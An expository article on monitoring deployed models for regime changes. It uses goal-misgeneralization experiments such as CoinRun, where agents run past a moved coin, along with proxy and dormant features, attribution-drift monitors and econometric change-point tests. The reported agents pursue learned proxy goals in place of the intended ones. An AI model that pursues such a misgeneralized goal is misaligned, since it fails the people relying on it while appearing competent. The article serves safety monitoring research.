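# Detecting when previously irrelevant features start to govern AI behaviour

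## How a feature that did not matter comes to matter

Machine-learning models are trained on examples gathered under one set of conditions. They rely on regularities in those examples, many of which hold only while the conditions stay the same. When conditions change, a property that made no difference in training can begin to affect what the model does or whether it is right. Statisticians and econometricians had tools for detecting such changes well before large neural networks were deployed. A change-point detector monitors incoming data and raises an alarm when their distribution seems to have changed. A regime-switching model includes a hidden state that moves between a few sets of conditions, and estimates that state from the data. Both can be used to monitor a deployed AI system, provided someone has first worked out what sort of change to look for.

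A *feature* is any measurable property of a case or its setting, whether or not the model uses it. A *heuristic* is a learned rule that links features to outputs and that worked under the training conditions.

### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known small example of such a failure comes from CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced to test how trained agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left of a level, a single coin lies at the far right, and fixed and moving obstacles stand between them. A level ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 steps. Only the coin gives a reward.

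Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 generated game levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely. In every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved it to a random reachable spot and tested the agent without further training. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going to the coin and going right had earned exactly the same reward during training, so training did not favour one over the other. The coin's position had been irrelevant to an agent that simply ran right, but after the change it determined whether the agent got the coin.

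Two further tests in the same paper narrow down what the agent had learned. A PPO agent has an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates the reward still to come. On 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The actor and critic had therefore learned different heuristics that had little to do with coins.

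How bad the failure looks depends on the scoring. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) retrained the standard *CoinRun* agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, where it collected the coin 59.13% of the time. A script that only moved or jumped to the right managed 55.50%. (Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, so their figures are not directly comparable.) The agent's small margin over the script plausibly reflects its skill at not dying. The 59% figure is awkward for anyone monitoring such a system, because a heuristic that no longer serves its purpose can still succeed more often than it fails. Armstrong and colleagues also let an agent look at 50 of the new levels without any reward, and used their own algorithm to generate two candidate goals that fitted the training data. An agent that pursued both goals reached 65.42%, and one that a human had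 told which goal was right reached 71.70%.

Variety in training helps a good deal. Langosco and colleagues found that randomising the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the failure and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level in training was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. Neither percentage is a safe guide for other tasks, though. In a maze game where the goal was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped heading for the corner where it usually lay.

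Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* how an agent with the wrong goal can pass training when the levels that would penalise it are rare. A level is *distinguishing* if pursuing the wrong goal there can lose reward, and rewards are scaled so that the loss on any level is at most 1. If a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most α on average. Real training stops within some margin ε of the best possible result, so this agent counts as fully trained whenever α ≤ ε. If it is then placed where a share β of the levels is distinguishing, and it loses more than C on each of those, its average loss is more than βC. The theorem shows that such an agent can pass training, but not that training will produce one. Their remedy is to have an adversary pick the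 training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. In their grid-world experiments this made the failure rarer but did not eliminate it, and the method requires that the developer can generate distinguishing levels before deployment.

If the developer cannot notice the change in use, someone or something else has to. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the CoinRun agent could do this itself. Their agent handed the next move to an expert whenever it was unusually uncertain about its action compared with training. This raised the score, but the requests clustered at the right-hand wall, after the agent had already missed the coin, and asking for help at random moments worked significantly better. An anomaly detector that read the agent's internal representation of the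 screen did about as well as random asking. To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies on the test levels themselves to decide when to call the expert. The policy that read the raw image called for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that read the agent's internal representation called 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without, probably because that representation does not include the coin at all. If so, a monitor that relies on it cannot detect the coin even when the coin is on the screen.

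### Regimes, shifts and alarms

A *label* is the true outcome used to check a prediction or an action. In CoinRun, the label is whether the agent got the coin. A *regime* is a period or set of conditions in which the relations between features, outcomes and model outputs stay the same, and moving the coin began a new regime. Machine-learning researchers call a change of regime *covariate shift* if the mix of inputs X changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes Y stays the same, meaning that P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. They call it *concept shift* if P(Y | X) changes.

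A *false alarm* is an alarm when nothing has changed. *Detection delay* is the time, or the number of cases, between a change and the alarm. Reducing one tends to increase the other. Trinh and colleagues set the help-seeking agent's threshold from training data, for instance at the 20th percentile of the agent's confidence in its preferred move. At that setting, a fifth of ordinary training steps fall below the threshold. A lower threshold would lead to fewer unnecessary requests to the expert, but the agent would also miss more real problems. If the agent asks for help only when it reaches the wall, most of the level has already passed and the alarm is of little use.

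### Omitted, proxy and dormant features

A small linear example illustrates the three ways a feature can come to matter. Let x and z be features that each equal +1 or −1 with equal probability and are independent unless stated otherwise. The outcome is y = 2x + e, where e is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The *residual* is the outcome minus the model's prediction.

| Case | Model predicts | In training | After the change | Residual after the change | Its variance |
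|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted feature | 2x | z has no effect on y | y = 2x + 3z + e | 3z + e | 9 + 1 = 10 |
| Proxy feature | 2z | z always equals x | z is independent of x | 2x − 2z + e | 8 + 1 = 9 |
| Dormant feature | 2x + 3z | z is always 0 | z is +1 or −1 | −3z + e | 9 + 1 = 10 |

In training, the residual is e in every row, with variance 1. No test of accuracy on the training distribution can distinguish these models from each other or from a model that is right for the right reasons. The average residual also stays at zero after each change, so a monitor that tracks only average error would miss all of the changes. Other signals reveal them, but which signal works depends on the case.

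An *omitted feature* is one that the model does not use but that begins to affect outcomes. Suppose a firm forecasts delivery times from distance, and a strike then closes some of its depots. Longer trips still take longer, so the old rule about distance still holds, but whether the local depot is open now matters more. Similarly, in the linear example, 2x is still the best prediction from x alone after the change, so refitting the model to new data on x would not improve it, and only adding z would.

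A *proxy feature* is one that the model uses because it was correlated with what matters in training, but the correlation later breaks down. When z becomes independent of x, the two still agree in half of all cases by chance, and in those cases the model predicts as well as before. In the other half, its prediction is off by 4 in either direction. Squaring this error and averaging over all cases gives the 8 in the table. A model that ignored z and always predicted 0 would have a residual variance of 5, so using the proxy is now worse than using no information. CoinRun is an example, with the coin's position as x and the end of the level as z. The row also contains an omitted feature, because x now affects outcomes and the model does not use it.

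Language models also learn proxies. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open OLMo-2 models on factual statements in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern (order of parts of speech). The 7-billion-parameter model then completed facts with an accuracy of 0.92 when they were written in their own area's pattern, but 0.51 when they were written in another area's. The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell further, from 0.94 to 0.40. Replacing key words with their antonyms while keeping the pattern barely hurt the 7-billion model (0.90), while a paraphrase that kept the meaning but changed the pattern reduced its accuracy to 0.75. The training set was built to produce this effect, but an OLMo-2 model without that training behaved similarly on a standard set of sentiment questions, falling from 0.85 to 0.48 when reworded prompts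 used a pattern from another domain.

The training data often cannot settle which proxy a model will learn. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the goal in training was a yellow line, and the test offered a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* followed this up with more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and found the choice arbitrary. The agents had learned to detect the goal through one particular colour channel, and retraining with only a different random seed could change their preference. Preferences were more predictable in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), which used a different maze and tested 108 agents in 276 new environments. A single score per object correctly predicted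 which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape tended to outweigh colour, and preferences from a first stage of training survived a second stage with a different goal. A developer who knows the whole training history may therefore be able to guess the likely proxies. However, the relative weight of colour and shape differed between this maze and Langosco and colleagues' maze, which is a reason to monitor more than the feature one expects to fail.

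A *dormant feature* is one that the model would respond to but that did not vary in training. In the example, the data fit a coefficient of 3 exactly as well as any other value. If the model is ax + bz and is trained by reducing the squared error (y − ax − bz)², the slope of that error with respect to b is −2z(y − ax − bz). This slope is zero whenever z is zero, so b keeps its starting value if z is zero throughout training.

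Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, documented the same mechanism in language models. A language model processes text as tokens, which are fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and stores a list of numbers (an embedding) for each one. Developers usually build the vocabulary separately from the model's training data, so some tokens rarely or never occur in training. In models with separate input and output embeddings, an absent token's input embedding stays near its small starting value, or shrinks towards zero if training steadily shrinks all weights. When such a token appears in use, the model may produce garbled or invented text. Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary as under-trained. They could find most of these tokens in advance from the embeddings, which is possible for few other dormant features.

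An earlier stage of training can also leave a dormant feature behind. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first taught a small language model to imitate two characters. One answered questions marked "Distribution: A" and refused those marked "Distribution: B", and the other did the reverse. They then ran reinforcement learning on A-marked questions alone, so the mark never varied. Accuracy on these questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on the same questions with the B mark fell from 0.40 to zero. In a variant that used years as marks, training on 2025 tasks left the model underperforming on 2026 and 2027 tasks, and further training on 2026 tasks did not improve performance on 2027 tasks. The setup is deliberately artificial, but dates are still a reasonable choice of feature, because the range of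 dates is fixed during training and shifts afterwards.

The dormant case is pure covariate shift because only the spread of z changes, not the rule for y, but the error variance still rises tenfold. The omitted case is concept shift. The proxy case shows that the classification depends partly on which variables are recorded. It is covariate shift for an observer who records both x and z, because y = 2x holds throughout, but concept shift for one who records only z, because the best prediction from z changes from 2z to 0.

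### Goodhart's law and the change in regime

Work on Goodhart's law describes a closely related failure. The law, in its original form, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Scott Garrabrant's essay *Goodhart Taxonomy* split it into four mechanisms. One of them, extremal Goodhart, concerns proxies that take extreme values: a taste for sugar served human ancestors well when sugar was scarce and went with nutrition, and serves people badly now that they can have as much as they like. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, then divided extremal Goodhart in two. In "model insufficiency" a single relationship holds everywhere, and the proxy was only ever a rough approximation to it. In "change in regime" the proxy M may be exactly right where people have observed it, and the true goal G follows a different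 rule elsewhere:

G = M + p, where M ≤ a
G = M + q, where M > a

(Manheim and Garrabrant call the two added terms x and y.) Suppose a regulator allows only states in which M is at least c, and keeps raising c to get more G. Once c passes a, every allowed state is in the second regime, but all the regulator's experience comes from the first.

Their two illustrations involve wind. In the first, an instrument may read systematically low in winds stronger than it was designed for, and this measurement error changes the relationship between measured speed and damage at that point. In the second, the difference is physical, because wind speed varies with height differently within the atmospheric boundary layer, the air nearest the ground, than above it. Someone who correctly learned the relationship within the layer and kept building higher would eventually reach heights where it no longer holds.

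In both illustrations, the system crosses the boundary only under selection pressure. That gives the optimiser some protection, since M visibly rises towards the edge of the familiar range. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), Manheim therefore advises against optimising too fast without outside checks, and adds that "we need to be able to detect the regime changes", a task he considers hard but well defined. A reader's comment on that essay describes another way for a proxy to drift, in which the landscape changes along dimensions that nobody knew were relevant. This happened in CoinRun when the experimenters, not the agent, moved the coin to the middle of the level. In the formula, the condition M > a becomes t ≥ τ, where t is time and τ is an unknown date. M can then look ordinary both before and after the change, and optimising less does not prevent it. G − M averages p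 before τ and q after it, and estimating τ from a stream of such differences is the basic problem of change-point statistics.

An AI system that keeps learning after deployment can fail this way too. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* points out that whenever such a system acts, one can treat that moment as the test and everything before it as the training. The first actions after τ still come from the old heuristic, and some may do harm before any label arrives to correct it.

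## Choosing which signal to monitor

A change-point detector needs a stream of numbers, but operators can compute the differences G − M only after they learn the true outcome of each case, and often they don't learn it in time. A lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Besides the model's errors, operators therefore monitor four signals that they can compute without knowing the outcome: the distribution of each input, the joint distribution of the inputs, the model's outputs, and its *attributions*. An attribution is a score for how much one feature contributed to one model output.

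### What each signal requires

Monitoring each input feature separately takes the fewest resources. The operator keeps values of each feature from a reference period and compares recent values with them, often using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This requires neither labels nor access to the model. However, it raises alarms about features the model ignores and misses changes in the relationships between features. With enough data, it also flags differences too small to matter. In *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022) therefore test whether two distributions differ by more than a chosen tolerance.

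To monitor the joint distribution, the operator has to store whole cases, so that values which occurred together stay together. A common method is to train a classifier to tell reference cases from new ones. Its AUC is the probability that it ranks a random new case above a random reference case, so an AUC of 0.5 means it cannot tell the two groups apart. The comparison can include features the model does not use, but it does not show whether a change affects the model.

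The model's outputs take up little storage, but changes that cancel each other out do not show up in them. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that adds two features, one ranging from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2. If the features swap ranges, the sum has the same distribution as before, although each feature now contributes a different amount.

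Errors are the only one of the five signals that measures harm directly, and the only one that requires labels. The operator must also match each label to the right prediction. On SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning platform, customers attach an identifier to each request and upload the label under the same identifier once they have it. Errors cannot be measured until the labels arrive, and they do not show which feature is responsible.

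Computing attributions requires the model's inputs and the ability to run the model on them, but no labels. SageMaker already captures inputs and outputs, and Nigenda and colleagues found that this capture changed processor and memory use by less than 1%. But a log of model inputs omits any feature the model does not take as input, and such features are central to two of the three linear cases.

### The three linear cases under each signal

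| Signal | What the operator records | Labels? | Omitted feature | Proxy feature | Dormant feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each input | x and z, separately | No | Misses | Misses | Detects |
| Joint inputs | x and z from the same case | No | Misses | Detects, if the log includes x | Detects |
| Outputs | Predictions | No | Misses | Misses | Detects |
| Squared errors | Predictions and outcomes | Yes | Detects (1 to 10) | Detects (1 to 9) | Detects (1 to 10) |
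| Attributions | Model inputs, plus the model itself | No | Misses | Misses | Detects |

When the omitted feature z begins to affect outcomes, the model and the joint distribution of x and z stay the same. Any signal computed only from the inputs and the model therefore has the same distribution before and after, so no label-free signal can detect the change, however refined.

In the proxy case, z's distribution stays the same, and so do those of the output and z's attribution, which both equal 2z. Only the pairing of x and z changes. A classifier that takes both as input can detect this, but its AUC cannot exceed 0.75, because x and z still agree in half of the new cases, and those look exactly like old ones. A small decision tree can represent "x and z differ", but a logistic regression on x and z cannot, because it only adds up weighted inputs, so its AUC stays at 0.5.

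The dormant feature z is easy to detect because it was always 0 and is +1 or −1 in the first new case. Its attribution jumps from 0 to +3 or −3. Input monitors also detect the change in z, but they would react the same way to a feature that the model ignores. Attributions show that the model is responding to z, and more strongly than to x, whose attribution is +2 or −2. The operator should track the size of the attributions or their whole distribution, not their mean, because the positive and negative values average out to zero.

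The change in attributions does not show that the model is wrong. If the true rule had been y = 2x + 3z + e all along, the attributions would have changed in the same way, but the error variance would have stayed at 1.

### How attribution monitoring works

The most widely used attributions are SHAP scores, which adapt the Shapley value from game theory. Let v(T) be the model's expected prediction when only the features in the set T are known. For a model with p features, the attribution of feature j is

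φⱼ = Σ [ |T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T) ]

where the sum runs over all sets T of the other features. This is the average change in the expected prediction when j becomes known, over every order in which the features could become known. The attributions for a case add up to its prediction minus the average prediction. For a linear model with independent features, φⱼ = aⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), where aⱼ is the coefficient and μⱼ the feature's mean. LIME, an alternative to SHAP, fits a simple model around each case. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, found that LIME detected shifts about as well as SHAP but took far longer to run, and warns that its scores can be unstable.

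Mougan and colleagues call a change in the distribution of attributions *explanation shift*, and detect it as follows:

1. Compute attributions on reference data that the model was not trained on, so that overfitting does not look like a change.
2. Compute attributions for the new cases with the same model.
3. Mark the reference cases 0 and the new cases 1, train a second classifier to tell them apart from their attributions alone, and measure its AUC on cases held back from its training.
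4. If the AUC is clearly above 0.5, check which features' attributions the classifier relies on, for example from its coefficients.

The attributions sum to the prediction minus a constant, so any change in the distribution of outputs also changes the joint distribution of attributions. But that joint distribution can also change when the distribution of outputs does not, as with the two features that swapped ranges.

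The choice of second classifier can decide whether the method works. Mougan and colleagues mostly use logistic regression, which would fail on the dormant feature because the feature's new attributions of +3 and −3 average to 0, the same as its old value. Logistic regression would have an AUC of 0.5, while a decision tree would have an AUC of 1.

The other choice is how to compute v(T) when features are correlated. The table above assumes that unknown features are drawn independently of the known ones. Another version of SHAP predicts the unknown features from the known ones. If the proxy model takes x as an input but gives it no weight, this version still gives x a nonzero attribution in training, because x predicts z. The attributions are then x for x and 2z − x for z. In training both are always +1 or −1, but after the change z's attribution is +3 or −3 whenever x and z disagree, so this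 version does detect the broken proxy. The drawback is that a feature the model ignores can now have a nonzero attribution, which removes one of the reasons for monitoring attributions.

### SageMaker's ranking score

SageMaker uses a simpler comparison. It ranks features by their overall attribution in the training data and again in recent data, and compares the rankings using a score called normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Let a(f) be feature f's attribution in training, fᵢ the feature ranked i-th in training, and f′ᵢ the feature ranked i-th now:

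NDCG = [ Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ] / [ Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ]

An NDCG score of 1 means that the feature ranking has not changed, and SageMaker raises an alert when the score falls below 0.9. In an example from AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, which uses a model of student data, class rank now has the highest attribution, followed by grade average and SAT score, and the NDCG is 0.69. Training attributions of 0.70 for SAT score, 0.50 for grade average and 0.05 for class rank would give this result, since (0.05 + 0.315 + 0.35) / (0.70 + 0.315 + 0.025) ≈ 0.69. The monitor supports only SHAP, according to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*.

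The formula uses the new ranking but not the new attributions, so the NDCG changes only when features change rank. If a feature's overall attribution is the average size of its attributions, x scores 2 and the dormant feature z scores 0 in training. Afterwards z scores 3 and ranks first, so the NDCG falls to 0.63 and triggers an alert. If the model's coefficient on z were 1.5 instead of 3, x would still rank first and the NDCG would stay at 1, even though the error variance would rise from 1 to 3.25.

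### Experiments on explanation shift

Mougan Navarro's thesis reports the experiments in most detail. In one, two features were normally distributed, the outcome was their product plus noise, and the model was a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. The correlation between the features then rose from 0 to 0.2, while each feature's own distribution stayed the same. With 50,000 cases before and after the change, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the inputs detected no significant change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but the same tests on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. In another experiment, a feature unrelated to the outcome shifted by 1. The input test detected the shift, while outputs and attributions stayed the same.

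Two larger comparisons varied the strength of a shift and measured each signal's correlation with it, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In the first, two features became steadily more correlated. In the second, the data given to an income-prediction model included a growing share of people from an ethnic group absent from its training data.

| Signal | Rising correlation | Unseen group, logistic regression model | Unseen group, boosted-tree model |
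|---|---|---|---|
| Each input (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Joint inputs (classifier) | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Outputs (Wasserstein distance) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Outputs (classifier) | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Attribution ranking (NDCG) | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Attributions (classifier) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Classifying attributions is the only method that did very well in all three columns, but its lead is small. The distance between output distributions came close in every column, and simple input tests did just as well for the unseen group. The 0.18 for joint inputs may be unfairly low, because if that classifier was a logistic regression, like the one on attributions, it could not represent a change in correlation. More importantly for an operator, a method that tracks the strength of a shift may still detect it slowly or raise many false alarms.

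The detector's AUC can also be low when the shift is large. Mougan Navarro tried 42 combinations of model and detector with half the new cases drawn from an unseen group, and got AUCs between 0.52 and 0.63. Very simple models, such as decision trees one or two levels deep, barely registered the shift.

One test used US census data, with models trained on California in 2014 and applied to every state in 2018. For most prediction tasks, Puerto Rico's attributions differed most from the reference data. In the income task, the main reason was place of birth, so an operator would know to start looking there. For predicting long commutes, the thesis reports the largest shift in Kansas. An earlier version of the work, *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023), reported Puerto Rico for that task too, with citizenship as the main feature, so the details of this test need some caution.

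### Do attribution shifts indicate harm?

The linear cases show that attributions can change without any harm and stay the same while the model fails. The evidence so far on how often this happens in practice is not encouraging. In *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) corrupted images with fog, noise, spatter and similar effects. They matched each corrupted image to its probable original and scored every pixel by how much its attribution had changed. If these scores reflected harm, restoring the high-scoring pixels should have recovered the most performance. Across four image datasets and eight kinds of corruption, the correlation was below 0.1 in 24 of 32 cases and never above 0.32. Their own method, which estimates how much each feature's shift adds to the model's loss, reached correlations between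 0.25 and 0.82.

Decker and colleagues found much the same with tabular data. They deleted a quarter of the values in one column and filled the gaps with the column's average. Across four datasets and two models, the correlation between the change in that column's attributions and the actual increase in loss ranged from −0.13 to 0.10. Their own method was only slightly better in most of these tests (0.03 to 0.43). In a third experiment, they took a model that had learned spoken digits from male voices and tested it on groups with more and more women. The share of attribution change in the frequencies that distinguish male from female voices did not rise accordingly.

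These experiments mostly test whether attributions identify the feature responsible for a loss. An overall alarm could still be useful when the diagnosis is poor, but the promise of a diagnosis is a large part of the case for monitoring attributions. Mougan Navarro also states in the thesis that the method cannot detect concept shift or predict a fall in performance without labels. With labels, one can fit a second model to the new data and use attributions to compare what the two models rely on.

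Newer evidence supports this. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) added noise to several datasets and compared the models' top features before and after. On a synthetic dataset, a random forest's AUC fell from 0.947 to 0.846 while its top five features stayed in the same order. On US consumer spending data, a different kind of noise barely changed the AUC (0.870 to 0.866), but only two of the top ten features kept their rank.

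The most worrying result came from COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. After a strong shift in age and race, the false positive rate rose from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for the other group. Age was not among the top five attributions before or after the shift, so an auditor who relied on those five would have had no warning.

Zafar and colleagues compared only rankings and top features, so a classifier using the full attributions might have done better. They also count it as a failure when attributions stay the same after the inputs change, even where the model lost no accuracy and an alarm would have been a nuisance. They propose combining several monitors and calling for an audit if any of them detects a change. This rule triggered an audit in all 22 of their test runs, including some in which performance did not fall, and they acknowledge that they have not yet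 tested for false alarms.

A more promising approach is to use errors to trigger an alarm and attributions to help explain it. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a system for supply-chain forecasting that uses SHAP to diagnose drift, and reports that this guides repairs better than errors alone.

### A rule for choosing

If labels arrive before wrong predictions can do much damage, the operator should monitor squared errors first, since they reveal all three kinds of change. Attributions can then help narrow down the cause, and regressing the errors on features the model does not use can reveal one that it should include.

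If labels arrive too late for that, the best substitute is the joint distribution of the model's inputs and any other recorded features that might plausibly matter, with a classifier that can pick up interactions. The operator should monitor attributions alongside it and use the combination to decide which cases to label first:

- If both change, the model is responding to something new, possibly a dormant feature. The cases with the most unusual attributions should be labelled first.
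- If the joint distribution changes but the attributions do not, either an irrelevant feature has moved or a proxy has broken down. Labels for the newly common combinations of features will show which.
- If neither changes, an omitted feature may still have begun to affect outcomes. The operator should label a small random sample at regular intervals even when there is no alarm.

If the log contains only the model's inputs, the second of these warnings may never appear, because the log may lack the feature that the proxy stood for. Adding such features usually takes little effort, but it has to happen before the change, or there will be no reference data to compare with.

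## Testing whether an omitted feature has begun to predict the errors

Once a feature z is in the log and outcomes are arriving, an operator can test directly whether z predicts the model's mistakes. The econometric method is to regress the residual e on z:

e = a + c·z + noise

If z tells us nothing about the outcome beyond what the model already captures, c is zero. The standard estimate of c, and the t-statistic that measures its distance from zero in standard errors, are

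ĉ = Σ (zᵢ − z̄) eᵢ / Σ (zᵢ − z̄)²

t = Σ (zᵢ − z̄) eᵢ / √[ Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² uᵢ² ]

where z̄ is the average of z and uᵢ is the part of eᵢ that the fitted line leaves unexplained. This form of t remains valid when the noise is larger for some values of z than for others. In a single test on plenty of data, a t beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

In the linear example, c goes from 0 to 3 when the omitted feature starts to affect outcomes. The regression also works for features the model already uses, since c becomes −2 for the broken proxy and −3 for the dormant feature. But the dormant feature has no estimate of c from the training period, because z never varied then, which makes the denominator zero.

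Knowing which feature to test greatly reduces the data needed. Suppose z adds 0.3z to the outcome instead of 3z. The residual variance then rises only from 1 to 1.09. With normally distributed noise, an operator who watches squared errors needs about 1,000 new cases before the expected rise amounts to two standard errors. With the regression on z, the operator needs about 45 before the expected coefficient amounts to two standard errors.

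### Tests on past data

The easiest case is one where the operator knows when the change would have happened. If a strike closed some depots on 1 March, the delivery firm can ask whether its errors depended on depot closures differently before and after that date. Gregory Chow's test, from 1960, fits the regression three times: to all n cases, to the cases before the date, and to the cases after it. If S is the sum of squared residuals from each fit and k is the number of coefficients (two here, a and c), the test statistic is

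F = [ (S_all − S_before − S_after) / k ] / [ (S_before + S_after) / (n − 2k) ]

Two separate lines always fit at least as well as one, but a large F means the improvement is too big to attribute to chance.

Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, warn that a change at some other time can also produce a significant F, so the result does not confirm the date tested. Their example of a known-date question is whether the US Federal Reserve set interest rates differently under different chairmen. An operator who picks the date after looking at a chart of the errors has also searched through many dates by eye, and the usual threshold does not allow for that search.

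Donald Andrews's 1993 test computes a similar statistic for every candidate date except those near the ends of the sample, and keeps the largest. The largest of many statistics is often high by chance, so the test needs a higher threshold. For one coefficient, with 15% of the sample excluded at each end, the threshold at the 5% significance level is about 8.7, compared with 3.8 for a single known date.

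Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended this to several breaks in 1998. Their procedure first tests the hypothesis of no breaks against the alternative of at least one. If the test rejects that hypothesis, the analyst tests one break against two, then two against three, and stops at the first test that fails to reject the smaller number. Boldea and Hall suggest allowing at most five breaks and running each test at the 1% level, which keeps the overall chance of a false finding to 5% or less.

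The published thresholds assume that the data are equally variable throughout, which is often wrong. US output and inflation, for instance, became much steadier after 1984. Boldea and Hall therefore recommend always simulating the threshold. The analyst fits one line to the whole sample and multiplies each residual by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1 (a random sign is enough). The analyst then adds the results back to the fitted line and recomputes the statistic. Repeating this 400 or 1,000 times shows how large the statistic gets when the coefficients are constant but the noise is as uneven as in the real data. Simulating the threshold also makes sense for an AI system whose errors vary more at some times than at others.

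Even with good thresholds, these tests work poorly as alarms. The usual settings require each regime to contain at least 15% of the sample, so after 1,000 cases the tests cannot place a break in the latest 150, where an operator most needs to find one.

### Testing again as each case arrives

An operator who reruns a test designed to be used once on the latest data after every new case will, with probability one, eventually find a break that does not exist, as Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) explain in *Monitoring Structural Change*.

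The reason is the law of the iterated logarithm. When nothing has changed, the t-statistic after n cases behaves roughly like a sum of n independent random terms, each with mean 0 and variance 1, divided by √n. According to the theorem, this quantity repeatedly comes close to √(2 ln ln n), however large n gets. Since √(2 ln ln n) grows without limit, t eventually passes any fixed threshold. The growth is so slow that √(2 ln ln n) is only 2.3 at a million cases, but t can pass a threshold as low as 1.96 by chance much earlier.

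Chu and colleagues' solution is a threshold that rises with time. Let T be the number of training cases, t the number of cases so far including those T, and α the acceptable probability of ever raising a false alarm. For a t-statistic that the operator recomputes on all the data so far, the rule is to raise an alarm when

(t-statistic)² > a² + ln(t/T), where 2[1 − Φ(a) + aφ(a)] = α

Here Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density functions. With α at 5%, the threshold for the t-statistic starts at 2.80 and reaches 3.18 when t is ten times T. This increase keeps the overall false-alarm probability at or below 5%, provided the training sample is large.

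Their other monitor is a CUSUM, which adds up evidence from the new cases only. Demetrescu, Schmidt and Taylor (2026), in *Real-Time Monitoring for Stock Return Predictability in Nonstationary Volatility Environments*, adapt it to the question of whether one particular variable has started to predict another. In simplified form, with z centred on zero, the detector is

M(t) = [ Σ zⱼeⱼ over the new cases ]² / [ Σ zⱼ²eⱼ² over the training cases ]

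and the operator raises an alarm when

M(t) > (t/T) · [ −2 ln α + ln(t/T) ]

If c is zero, the products zⱼeⱼ average zero and their sum has no trend. The signed square root of M(t) then has a standard deviation of 1 at t = 2T and 3 at t = 10T, while its boundary at α = 5% is 3.7 and 9.1. If c is not zero, each new case adds about the same amount on average, so the sum grows in proportion to the number of cases and eventually crosses the boundary, which grows only a little faster than the square root of that number.

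The monitor becomes less sensitive the longer it runs. In the example with an effect of 0.3z and 100 training cases, the expected sum crosses the boundary after about 130 cases if the change comes at the start of monitoring. If the change comes after 900 uneventful cases, the expected sum crosses about 360 cases later. Restarting the monitor from time to time would restore its sensitivity, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

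### Monitoring predictors of stock returns

Financial economists face the omitted-feature problem when they forecast the equity premium (the return on shares minus the return on Treasury bills). Their benchmark forecast is the premium's past average, which uses no features, so every candidate predictor is an omitted feature. A predictor that starts to work may soon stop working, because investors who notice it will trade on it until the opportunity disappears.

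Harvey, Leybourne and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Detection of Regimes of Predictability in the U.S. Equity Premium*, designed a monitor for the start of such a regime. Every month they regress returns on the previous month's value of the predictor, using only the latest m months, and compute the t-statistic given above. A short window keeps old data from masking a new relation, but it also makes the usual thresholds unreliable. Many of these predictors distort t because they drift slowly and their movements are correlated with returns. For example, a jump in share prices means a high return and a lower ratio of dividends to prices.

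Harvey and colleagues do not try to remove the distortion. They compute t for every m-month window in a training period, where it has the same distortion, and set the threshold from those values. Their simplest rule, MAX, raises an alarm when t in the monitoring period exceeds the largest t from training. (They look for positive effects only, and reverse the sign of predictors that theory expects to have a negative one.)

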